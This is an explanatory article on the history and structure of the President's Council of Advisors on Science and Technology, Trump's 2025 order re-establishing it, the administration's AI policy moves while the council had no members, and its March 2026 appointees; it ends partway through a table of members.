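# Trump's science and technology council (PCAST) and its 2026 technology-executive members

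## What the President's science council is and how it works

On 25 March 2026 President Donald Trump appointed the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

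PCAST is a panel, drawn mainly from outside government, that advises the US president through reports and letters. It cannot issue rules, fund programmes or order an agency to do anything. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes the members as "eminent volunteer experts". They receive travel costs but no pay.

Successive presidents have created the council by executive order, a written directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress and that a later president can revoke. Trump signed the present one, Executive Order 14177 (the 2025 order), on 23 January 2025, citing "the authority vested in me as President" (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Federal Register, 2025). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, manages the council. OSTP has a firmer legal basis than the council because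 Congress established it by statute and the Senate must confirm its director.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, requires outside advisory committees such as PCAST to be balanced in viewpoint and, with exceptions, to meet in public. PCAST's members serve as special government employees, who work for the US government temporarily and are expected to serve at most 130 days in any 365. The many company chiefs on the council may keep their private jobs while they serve.

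### From Roosevelt's board to the present council

The White House announcement of March 2026 traces the council back to the Science Advisory Board, which Franklin D. Roosevelt created in 1933. Without a basis in law, the early boards rarely lasted. New presidents often disbanded them, then created others when they needed advice again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). The announcement simplifies this history by saying that each president since Roosevelt has had a similar council.

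Harry Truman set up an earlier version of the council, the Science Advisory Committee, in 1951. It was part of the Office of Defense Mobilization and dealt with military research. In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellite, Dwight Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. It had a budget of more than $10 million a year in today's dollars and access to the president, but presidents did not always follow its advice. For example, its members advised John F. Kennedy against a crewed Moon landing because of the cost, but he went ahead.

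The relationship broke down under Richard Nixon. One member publicly opposed the supersonic airliner that the administration backed. In 1973 Nixon abolished the White House science office, accepted the committee members' customary resignations and appointed no replacements. Congress responded in 1976 by passing an act, which Gerald Ford signed, that created OSTP as a permanent science office for the president. Presidents remained free to arrange outside advice as they liked. Ronald Reagan settled for a smaller White House Science Council, which reported to his science adviser, George Keyworth, rather than to him.

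George H. W. Bush created the first PCAST in 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), every president since has re-established it with small changes, whereas administrations did not consistently renew the bodies that came before it. Trump first re-established PCAST in October 2019, and Thomas and Ambrose (2019) described this as following precedent.

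Evans and Matthews, two researchers at Rice University, interviewed 19 former members and worked through the archives for *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), the fullest account of what these councils did. The table combines their counts with the dates of the orders.

| President | Order | Output | Contact with the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | 1990 | 7 reports | First meeting held at Camp David |
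| Bill Clinton | 1993 | 23 publications, 14 of them letters | Absent until the third meeting |
| George W. Bush | 2001 | 18 reports | Accounts differ |
| Barack Obama | 2010 (at work from 2009) | 36 reports and letters | Frequent |
| Donald Trump, first term | 2019 | 3 reports | None |
| Joe Biden | 2021 | No full count | Once or twice a year |

Time and money explain a good deal of the difference between the councils in the table, so it is not a reliable ranking of presidents by their interest in science. Obama's attendance helped his council, but the council also had eight years and a larger budget than usual. Trump's first council had about fifteen months, because he did not appoint members until after the Senate had confirmed a science adviser, two years into the term. It produced three reports in that time, which is roughly the yearly rate of George W. Bush's council.

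The council has long been short of money. The Department of Energy has paid for it since 2012, and in the 2020 budget year set aside an estimated $812,000, enough for travel, meetings and up to two staff. Under President Clinton, funds ran so low that one member, David E. Shaw, paid privately for a report on technology in education, which became known as the Shaw Report.

Evans and Matthews distinguish two ways presidents use such a council. The instrumental use is to get recommendations that officials can act on, and the symbolic use is to have famous members lend their standing to the president's policies. Every council so far has served both purposes, and the White House has sought press attention at the launch whether or not the president later turned up.

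### How a report comes about

The president can ask the council for a study in an order, a letter or a meeting, and members can propose their own topics. Either way, the science adviser (the informal title of the president's chief science official, usually the head of OSTP) has to approve the topic after consulting the president and senior White House staff. At the first meeting of Obama's council, members offered a list of possible subjects, and Obama picked pandemics and faster vaccine development. Biden sent the incoming science adviser, Eric Lander, a letter with five questions. Congress has also given the council some standing work, chiefly regular reviews of federal research programmes in nanotechnology and computing.

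The council then hands the topic to a subcommittee or working group, typically of about ten people, with a council member as chair or co-chair. Most of the work happens in these smaller groups, and in private, because FACA's rules on open meetings do not bind them as they do the full council. Chairing a study can take tens of hours a week, and some professors on Obama's council asked their universities for lighter duties. By contrast, the co-chairs of George W. Bush's council told their successors that a quarter of its 35 members had become inactive over time.

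The names on the cover of a council report are not a reliable guide to who drafted it, and accounts differ on how much of the writing staff do. The science journalist Dan Garisto, in Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, reported that the reports are largely the work of staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research centre that the National Science Foundation funds to support OSTP. Evans and Matthews describe a smaller role for the institute's staff, who do background research and help with the writing, as do visiting policy fellows. In their account, the working group then revises the drafts. The balance probably shifts from one study to the next.

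Before finalising a report, the council can also seek reactions from the officials who would have to carry it out. D. Allan Bromley, who chaired the first PCAST, sent drafts to the Cabinet for comment. Former members call this "socialising" the recommendations, and it makes the government more likely to accept them. One member of Obama's council described the body as a "reflection of the executive branch".

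The full council then votes on the report in a public meeting, which OSTP must announce at least 15 days ahead. Members of the public can send written comments at any time or ask to speak. Under Biden, PCAST allowed two minutes per speaker and ten minutes in total, and posted the meeting minutes about 45 days later.

After the vote, the report goes to the president and is now also published online. The first PCAST wrote its seven reports only for President George H. W. Bush. OSTP published them all at once in December 1992, after a group of publishers had sued it for breaching FACA.

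No law obliges a president to accept the council's recommendations. OSTP must report each year to the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, on what the government did in response, but it may report that the government did nothing. If the president ignores a recommendation, the council can still hope that someone else acts on it. Evans and Matthews credit a 2015 report on hearing technology with the change in federal rules that let Americans buy hearing aids over the counter, and a 2016 report on forensic evidence with giving courts new scientific grounds for deciding what to admit. They trace a White House office for pandemic preparedness, created in 2015, to the council's 2009 report on the H1N1 flu.

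These are the successes that people remember, and the accounts of them rest partly on the recollections of those involved. Evans and Matthews call for more research on how often a recommendation becomes a budget request, a regulation or a law. Nobody has yet calculated what share of PCAST's recommendations the government adopted.

### The 2024 report on AI in research

The Biden council's report on AI went through all these stages in about seven months. Members briefed Biden on AI in September 2023 (McKenzie, 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). On 30 October he signed a broad executive order on AI, in which he asked the council to report on how the technology could help research into major social and global problems. He assigned national security, jobs, intellectual property, education and criminal justice to other reports and other parts of government, so the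 council was not asked to assess the dangers of AI in general.

The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the working group of ten members. Half of the members worked for companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google Cloud, the chipmaker AMD and the manufacturer 3M. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, is also one of Trump's 13 appointees. In an appendix to *Supercharging Research* (2024), PCAST listed 18 "external experts" it had consulted, five of whom worked in the White House. It also thanked a team from the Science and Technology Policy Institute for help with "research and analyses". This suggests that the team did not write the report, but acknowledgements rarely give a full record of who did what.

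The council argued that AI speeds up science mainly by reducing the number of possibilities researchers have to test. Making and testing a new material or drug is slow and expensive, so a model that picks out the most likely candidates saves laboratory time even if many of those candidates fail. AI can also replace parts of simulations that need a lot of computing power, as in weather forecasting, and find patterns in data too large or messy for older methods. The council also warned of wrong or biased results, heavy energy use, scarce data and deliberate misuse. To address these problems, it recommended that experts supervise the tools and check their output.

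Five recommendations followed:

1. Expand and fully fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers who cannot afford their own.
2. Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data.
3. Support AI research that joins universities, companies and government laboratories.
4. Have funding agencies consider asking scientists for plans for the responsible use of AI.
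5. Encourage experiments with AI assistants in scientific work.

The full council took up the report in a one-hour online meeting on 23 April 2024. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), show that Tao presented the examples and Greene the recommendations, and members then asked questions. Tao's first example was the use of AI to predict millions of new stable materials. Greene, who works on correlated electron materials, later said that nobody in that field believed the discoveries of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind would help to identify new ones. William Dally of Nvidia said it was critical to fund NAIRR at once and warned that the United States could lose its lead by underinvesting. Nvidia sells the processors that such a resource would need, though there is a fair case for Dally's view and many academics share it.

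The council approved the report unanimously, then heard from one member of the public for two minutes. The working group had already settled the substance in private, so a comment at that point probably could not have changed anything.

PCAST (2024) released the report on 29 April, with a covering letter to Biden. The White House planned an event on 6 May to mark the report and the first release of NAIRR computing time to researchers, according to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST opportunities at the AI research frontier* (2024).

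The recommendation on NAIRR is the easiest of the five to follow up. An earlier federal task force had estimated its cost at about $500 million a year for six years. When the council wrote, NAIRR was a small pilot running on donated resources, and Congress had appropriated no dedicated money for it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that by late July more than 80 research teams had received computing time or other resources through the pilot. The council can hardly take credit for this progress, because the pilot had opened in January, three months before the report, and the first awards were ready within days of publication. The council's central request, full funding at the scale the task force had proposed, went to Congress, which does not answer to PCAST or the president.

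Success is hard even to define for the other four. The council mostly urged agencies to widen existing programmes or "consider updating" their guidelines, and an agency can do a little of either without anyone knowing whether the report was the reason.

In their last letter to Biden, in January 2025, the council's members criticised Congress for not funding research at the levels the administration had requested, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Tao wrote online the same month that the next administration was unlikely to carry out many of the council's recommendations directly, but he added that no one had acted on several proposals from Obama's council until Biden's presidency.

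## The January 2025 order that re-established the council

Trump signed the 2025 order on his fourth day back in office, 14 months before he appointed any outside members. Some news reports on the appointments wrongly placed the two events closer together. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* dates the signing to the week of the appointments, and Deseret News (2026) dates it to about two months before them. The White House release on the appointments may have added to the confusion, because it mentioned an executive order without giving its date.

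### What the order provides

The order takes up three pages of the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. It opens with a statement of purpose that imposes no duties. In it, Trump recalls Edison's lightbulb, the Wright brothers and the Moon landing, then says that AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology define the next "frontier". He argues that rival countries are racing to exploit these technologies, so national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Entrepreneurs, private companies and research institutions are to achieve this. In a second paragraph, he complains of "ideological dogmas" in science and then establishes the council.

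The council can have up to 24 members. Two seats belong to White House officials, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (the science adviser) and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (often called the "AI czar"). If the science adviser also heads OSTP, as Kratsios does, the adviser may add the US chief technology officer. The president fills the remaining 21 or 22 seats from outside the federal government. These members must be "distinguished individuals" with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The order has no quota for working scientists and no cap on company executives, so any legal limit on the mix has to come from FACA.

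The same two officials serve as co-chairs and may pick up to two vice chairs from the outside members. The order assigns the co-chair roles to offices rather than to named people, so when Sacks left the AI post in March 2026, it became unclear whether he could stay on as co-chair.

Under the section on functions, the council advises the president on "science, technology, education, and innovation policy". It also supplies the technical information he needs for policy on the economy, workers, national and homeland security "and other topics", a phrase that leaves the remit open. Its specific tasks are to:

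- answer requests from the president or the co-chairs;
- gather ideas from researchers, companies, universities, national laboratories, state, local and Tribal governments, foundations and nonprofit groups;
- do the standing work on high-performance computing and nanotechnology that Congress assigned in laws of 1991 and 2003;
- advise the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, when that body asks.

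The order requires the members to "meet regularly" but does not specify how often. It also sets no deadline for the president to appoint them, so Trump could leave the outside seats empty for more than a year.

The administrative clauses give the co-chairs most of the practical power. Agency heads must provide scientific and technical information when the co-chairs request it, as far as the law allows. The council may set up subcommittees and temporary working groups in consultation with the co-chairs. If a study involves classified matters, the co-chairs may request security clearances for members or subcommittee participants through the government's ordinary process, under rules from 1995. The order gives subcommittees no right to obtain classified documents. Each person needs a clearance, which the co-chairs can only request. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, merged two of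 these clauses when it reported that PCAST could form subcommittees to obtain classified documents.

Council members serve without pay under the order. The Department of Energy funds the council and must use money Congress has already appropriated. The Secretary of Energy carries out the president's duties towards the council under FACA, except for reporting to Congress.

Trump's order revoked the one under which Joe Biden's council had worked, and which Biden had extended to 30 September 2025. The closing provisions are standard for executive orders. One of them denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so anyone challenging the council's membership or meetings would have to rely on a statute such as FACA.

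### Compared with the orders of 2019 and 2021

| | Trump, October 2019 | Biden, January 2021 | Trump, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the order | 13895 | 14007 | 14177 |
| Largest size | 17 | 26, later 32 | 24 |
| Chairs | OSTP director alone | Science adviser with one or two outside members | Science adviser and Special Advisor for AI and Crypto |
| Vice chairs | No provision | Up to three | Up to two |
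| Technologies named in the opening section | AI, quantum information science | None | AI, quantum computing, advanced biotechnology |
| Policy areas named | Economy, workers, national and homeland security | The same, plus education, energy, environment, public health and racial equity | The same as in 2019 |
| Duration | Two years | Two years | Two years |

Much of the 2025 order combines text from Trump's 2019 order and Biden's 2021 order. The sentences on what the council advises about are word for word the same as those in Trump's 2019 order, as printed in the Federal Register. The list of people to consult is identical to the one in Biden's order (White House, 2021), including the Tribal governments and foundations that Trump had left out in 2019. The clauses on subcommittees and security clearances also follow Biden's closely, with "Co-Chairs" in place of "Science Advisor". On paper,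 the council's working methods hardly changed between Biden and Trump.

The limit of 24 members falls between the two earlier ones. FedScoop's *Trump re-establishes PCAST, says it will pursue science without 'ideological agendas'* gives the limit under Biden as 26, which was the original figure, but Biden raised it to 32 in September 2021 through the White House's *Executive Order 14044* (2021). His council later had 28 members, 20 of whom belonged to the National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific societies, according to the Biden White House's page on the council.

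A larger change is that the 2025 order gives both chairs to White House officials, so an outsider can be at most a vice chair. Under Biden, at least one co-chair had to come from outside government, and his co-chairs included the chemist Frances Arnold and the geophysicist Maria Zuber. Trump's 2019 order had no outside chair either. The council lost some independence, though probably not much, since the science adviser already held one of the chairs under Biden. An outside co-chair could press for subjects the White House would rather avoid, and could speak publicly for the council without also speaking for the administration.

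Trump also dropped energy, the environment, public health and racial equity from the list of policy areas, returning it to its 2019 form. The council can still study climate change or vaccines under "other topics", but nothing in the order now points members towards either subject.

The three orders differ most in tone. Biden's begins with a short paragraph on making "evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data". Trump's 2019 order is more patriotic, with praise for "free-market capitalism" and a call for "American technological dominance", but it also honours the scientists and engineers who have advised the government since the Second World War. In 2025 Trump kept the call for dominance and complained that dogmas in science, medicine and technology "elevate group identity above individual achievement", enforce conformity, bring politics into the scientific method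 and have undermined public trust in science.

He named no programme, university or agency as responsible for the loss of trust and cited no evidence of it. One plausible target is Biden's council, which had pointed out on its web page that women made up half of its members for the first time, and that people of colour and immigrants made up more than a third. Even so, all three orders require members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", including the one with the complaint about group identity.

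The later sections of the order do not put the passage into effect, and the council has no duty to look for dogmas, review grants or report on bias. The White House *Fact Sheet* that accompanied the order refers to "merit-based achievement" and to a council that would "restore excellence", which suggests that the passage was meant mainly to indicate the kind of people Trump would appoint and the kind of science policy he wanted. The administration also promised "evidence-based recommendations" in the fact sheet, a phrase that does not appear in the order.

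In his first term, Trump signed an order re-establishing the council more than 33 months after the last meeting of Barack Obama's council, according to *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019). He named seven members the same day, six of whom worked for companies. In his second term, he signed the order almost immediately but named members much later. Measured from each inauguration, the second council still got its first outside members more than a year and a half sooner than the first.

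### Is it an order about AI?

Within a day of the signing, the council was being described as focused on AI. Harvey (2025), in *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*, predicted that climate and environmental science would get less attention than AI and cryptocurrency. Harvey based this prediction on the people Trump had picked: Sacks, Kratsios and Lynne Parker, the founding director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, who was to be the council's executive director. The Quantum Insider, a trade site for the quantum industry, instead emphasized quantum technology in its headline about the same order, *President Revamps Science Advisory Council With Focus on Quantum, Other Emerging Technologies* (2025).

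The order's text supports the quantum reading about as much as the AI one. It uses the words "artificial intelligence" once, in the purpose section, alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, and "AI" twice, both times in Sacks's job title. The council's listed functions do not mention AI, and the only technologies they include, high-performance computing and nanotechnology, come from the older laws. The White House fact sheet refers to "critical and emerging technologies" in general, and its list of achievements from Trump's first term covers AI, quantum research, self-driving cars, drones, biotechnology and 5G. Mentioning AI was not new either, since Trump had already done so in 2019.

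The second chair is better evidence that the order is about AI. Under the 2019 and 2021 orders, the science adviser was the only official besides the president who could ask the council for a study. Trump gave an equal share of that power to an official responsible for AI and cryptocurrency, but created no comparable seat for quantum computing, biotechnology, energy or medicine. This makes it easier for AI to get onto the agenda, but it does not confine the council to AI. By the same reasoning, the order would be as much about cryptocurrency, which it mentions only in that official's title.

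In a separate order signed the same day (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave the science adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. Kratsios and Sacks therefore received the administration's main AI assignment as White House officials and did not need the council to carry it out. The White House published the plan in July 2025, when the council still had no outside members.

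Biden's order named no new technology, but his council produced a report on AI in research because he asked for one almost three years later. This is another reason not to read too much into the founding text, since a president's requests and choice of members shape the work far more than the order's wording does. For Trump's council, the evidence on both was still mixed in March 2026. The White House announced that the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers, and did not mention AI, while Sacks wrote in his own post that the members would help America win in "artificial intelligence and other cutting-edge technologies".

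The 2025 order can fairly be called a technology order that makes an AI official one of the council's chairs. The term "AI-focused" describes some of the council's people better than it describes the order.

### How long the council lasts

Under the order, the council would have ended on 23 January 2027, two years after the signing, unless the president extended it. FACA sets the same two-year limit for most advisory committees, and presidents usually renew many of them at once.

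Trump renewed PCAST with Executive Order 14354 of 29 September 2025, which the Federal Register (2025) published a week later. The order continues 21 committees until 30 September 2027, and lists PCAST between a board on historically black colleges and an advisory committee for a national monument in Utah. Biden had renewed his own council in the same way, as one of 37 committees in the White House's *Executive Order 14109* (2023). The shorter list in 2025 suggests that the Trump administration dropped some committees, but PCAST's inclusion is weak evidence of any special interest in the council, which had no outside members at the time.

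Trump appointed 13 members in March 2026. The renewal gives them 18 months before the council lapses, instead of the ten they would have had under the original date. Neither order supports an end date of March 2028, which would come from counting two years from the March 2026 appointments instead of from the founding order.

The 2025 order remains the council's legal basis. In August 2026, the Federal Register's record of changes to the order listed the renewal but no amendments. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Four weeks later, OSTP's page on the council still listed Executive Order 14177 as its foundation. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he will have to renew the council at least once more if he wants its advice until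 then.

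## Fourteen months without appointed members

From 23 January 2025 to 24 March 2026, the council had two co-chairs and no announced outside members. McKenzie (2024) reported in *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'* that Trump had picked Sacks in December 2024 to lead the council. Kratsios held his seat as science adviser, a post that needs no Senate vote. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025, exactly a year before Trump named the members.

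The 2025 order also let Kratsios add the US chief technology officer, but the Senate did not confirm one until December, when it approved Ethan Klein (Collins, 2025, *White House Names Former OSTP Adviser Ethan Klein*). Even with Klein, the council would have consisted only of government officials.

### How the delay compares with earlier ones

Trump's second council waited longer for its members than Obama's or Biden's, but less than half as long as his first.

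| Council | Executive order | Members named | Time from inauguration to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | April 2010 | 27 April 2009 | 3 months |
| Trump, first term | 22 October 2019 | First seven, 22 October 2019 | 33 months |
| Biden | January 2021 | Full roster of 30, 22 September 2021 | 8 months |
| Trump, second term | 23 January 2025 | First 13, 25 March 2026 | 14 months |

The date for Obama comes from John Holdren, who directed OSTP at the time and told Eos in 2019 that the president had announced the council "fully formed". The date for Biden comes from the White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021). Ambrose (2021) reports in *Biden Fills Out President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* that Biden had already chosen outside co-chairs earlier that year. His council therefore had some outsiders before the eight months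 were over.

The second Trump council ranks last when the count starts from the order instead of the inauguration, so signing the order early gained it very little. Trump's first council held its opening meeting the month after its order, as E&E News' *Trump adds academics to industry-stacked science panel* reported.

The White House does not appear to have explained the delay. Vetting may account for some of it. In 2019 nine further appointees had to wait for clearance, but the White House announced two of them within weeks. Clearance alone seems unlikely to have delayed an entire council for more than a year.

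Holdren called the late start one of the first Trump council's "three big handicaps". The delay matters less this time because members appointed in March 2026 could serve for almost 34 months before Trump's term ends, more than twice as long as their predecessors had.

### Lynne Parker's seven months

Parker, the council's executive director, was a roboticist from the University of Tennessee and OSTP's principal deputy director, its second-highest official. Trump's first council had a staff director, Edward McGinnis, who came from the Department of Energy, as Thomas and Ambrose reported. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* described Parker's council job as a new position, which may be true of the title.

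Parker had served under both Trump and Biden before resigning in August 2022, and returned in January 2025. In August 2025 she announced on LinkedIn that she was "passing the torch" and returning to retirement in Tennessee. She wrote that she had come back to help OSTP "hit the ground running". According to MeriTalk, the achievements she listed were national initiatives on AI and education, progress on drones and a "gold standard" for science. She did not list launching PCAST. The White House did not immediately respond to questions about her exit, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*.

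Nobody had announced a successor by April 2026, according to *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST*, an article from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. The White House does not appear to have named one since. The empty post probably made little practical difference while the council had no members, but it suggests that getting the council started was not a priority, particularly as both co-chairs had other White House jobs and Sacks was only a part-time special government employee.

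### The letter from Congress

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and 24 other Democratic Members of Congress (2026) wrote to the two co-chairs on 19 February 2026 to ask what the council had been doing. They had found no recent public record of its progress or membership. The latest material they could find on OSTP's website dated from 2021, and OSTP's review of the administration's first year in science and technology did not mention PCAST. They took this as a sign of "a lack of substantive action".

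Biden's council published reports until January 2025, so the 2021 date is a misleading measure of the council's output. The 2021 document cited in the letter is a review of computing research from the end of Trump's first term. The gap presumably exists because the new administration did not keep the later reports online. The rest of the complaint is accurate, since the council had no outside members to list and no public work to report.

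The signatories requested a formal report on the council's current membership, initiatives, planned meetings and any achievements from the past year. They set no deadline. They also asked Kratsios and Sacks to commit to more federal funding for research and science education, and this second request takes up most of the letter.

Their figures on research cuts come from Trump's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026:

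- Total federal research and development would have fallen by 22 percent from the 2025 level.
- NASA, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy would each have lost at least 20 percent.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, including for AI, would have lost 43 percent.
- The Department of Defense would have lost 9.5 percent. The letter describes this as a cut to the department's overall funding, but the estimate it cites covers research and development, so the figure probably refers to that alone.

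Congress had rejected the proposed deep cuts the month before, in a bipartisan spending package. The signatories acknowledged this but argued that the agencies would still receive less than they needed and less than Congress had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act.

The signatories' comparison on AI funding is looser. In 2021, a national commission recommended that federal spending on AI research reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. The signatories put actual spending over five years at $3.3 billion, "roughly one-tenth" of the recommendation. They compare a five-year total with a single-year target, so either the shortfall was much larger than they suggested or one of the figures is mislabelled.

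To show what public research money can do, they pointed out that the National Science Foundation had supported the work behind Google's original search algorithm. Five weeks later, Trump appointed Sergey Brin, one of the two students who developed the algorithm, to the council.

Neither Kratsios nor Sacks appears to have replied publicly. The March appointments settled the question about membership, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted them, and vetting of the 13 people had probably begun before it arrived.

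### AI policy in the meantime

The administration produced three major statements of AI policy while the council had no outside members: an action plan, an executive order against state AI laws and a set of proposals for Congress. Sacks and Kratsios had a part in all three, but as White House officials. Presidents do not normally ask PCAST to write such documents, so its absence from the drafting was not unusual. However, Biden's council had briefed him on AI the month before he signed his own AI order, and Trump had no equivalent group to brief him.

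**The AI Action Plan.** Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The order that commissioned the plan, as printed in the Federal Register, required them to coordinate with Trump's economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and relevant agencies, but gave PCAST no role.

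Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser, drafted much of the plan. He joined in April 2025 and left in the same week as Parker. Ball told Lawfare that his job was to "heavily involve" leading the drafting, and Statecraft, an interview series with former officials, calls him the plan's "organizing author".

Companies could give OSTP their views without a seat on PCAST. OSTP invited public comments in February 2025, and Just Security lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Business Roundtable among the respondents, along with universities and civil society groups. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post from the day the plan came out, Ball thanked the federal agencies and the thousands of people who had commented, and called the public's input "essential".

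Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, under three headings. The innovation part would mainly remove regulations that slow AI down. It would also limit federal purchases of language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The infrastructure part would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and energy projects, and expand the electricity grid. The international part combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on chip exports and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

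The three officials' support for the NAIRR pilot overlaps with the work of Biden's council. They wanted to build a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the pilot, which probably means something smaller than the fully funded resource that council had requested. The pilot had plenty of other supporters, so the overlap is poor evidence that anyone was following the council's advice.

**Moves towards federal preemption.** The Action Plan moved only partly towards preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state rules interfered with its work. The plan also included a promise not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, nevertheless described the plan as another attempt to stop states from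 making their own AI rules. Later in 2025, an attempt to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He argued that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. His main example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, though most such bills never become law.

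An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. As printed in the Federal Register, it provides for:

- a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- a Commerce Department review to identify "onerous" state laws;
- the loss of some federal broadband money for states with such laws, and possibly of other grants;
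- proceedings at two regulators, one on a national disclosure standard for AI models and the other on state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs";
- a proposal for legislation, which the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and the science adviser were to write together.

Sacks's post has a role in every one of these provisions and Kratsios's in three of them. The council has none.

The White House published the proposal for legislation on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It has no named authors, but *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as the direct result of the December assignment to Sacks and Kratsios. Unlike the Action Plan, it is addressed to Congress, which would have to pass a law before any of the preemption took effect.

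Six of its seven sections cover children, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation and workers. The White House wants Congress to require age checks and safety features on AI services that minors are likely to use, and to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal but would leave the question to the courts. It opposes any new federal body to regulate AI and prefers to rely on existing regulators and industry standards. It also wants national security agencies to have enough technical expertise to understand the most advanced models.

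The seventh section, on preemption, would bar states from regulating the development of AI, penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully, or unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers over data centres and control over their own use of AI. In the accompanying release, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the White House listed only the first six subjects as objectives, but said the framework could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States".

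In December Trump ruled out preempting lawful state AI laws on child safety. The framework protects "generally applicable" state laws on children, such as bans on sexual abuse material, but it is unclear whether a state could keep a law written specifically for chatbots.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026) cast doubt on the proposal's chances. Two days later, Trump filled 13 of the council's empty seats, several with the heads of companies that had a commercial interest in preemption.

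## The thirteen appointments of 25 March 2026

The White House announced the appointments in a release of a few short paragraphs, which listed the 13 members alphabetically, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to Mark Zuckerberg, without titles or employers. The White House wrote that under Trump the council would focus on the "opportunities and challenges that emerging technologies present to the American workforce". It also said it would name more members "in the near future", up to the limit of 24, and give details of the first meeting.

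Accounts differ on how many seats remained. Kenny Evans, who wrote the history of the councils with Matthews, said that Trump could name as many as 11 more people, which is the limit of 24 minus the 13 appointees. Timmer (2026), in *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists*, counted nine vacancies. Nine is the better figure because the two co-chairs also count towards the limit. It would fall to eight if Kratsios added the US chief technology officer.

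Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days. The White House set no such deadline in its release.

The two co-chairs described the council's purpose differently. Kratsios wrote on X that it "unites America's brightest minds" and repeated the line about the American worker, while Sacks wrote of ensuring "that America leads—and wins" in AI and other technologies. Zuckerberg's statement was closer to Sacks's. He told the news agency AFP that the United States "has the opportunity to lead the world in AI" and that he looked forward to working with "other industry leaders", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump names tech titans to science advisory council*. The physicist John Martinis, another appointee, told the journal Nature only that he was "honoured to be on the committee".

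The membership fits Sacks's description better than the official one. None of the 13 is a labour economist, a trade unionist or a teacher in a school or community college. Most know the American workforce as employers, which is relevant experience but covers only one side of the subject.

### Who the members are

Members' posts that the release left out come from news reports, including FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. The table's last column gives each member's main commercial connection with AI, if any.

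| Member | Post in March 2026 | Highest training | Field | Part in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder and general partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Bachelor's, computer science | Venture capital | Investment |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | Master's, computer science | Internet search, AI | Models, chips, cloud |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair and former chief executive, Oracle | Law degree | Business software | Cloud |
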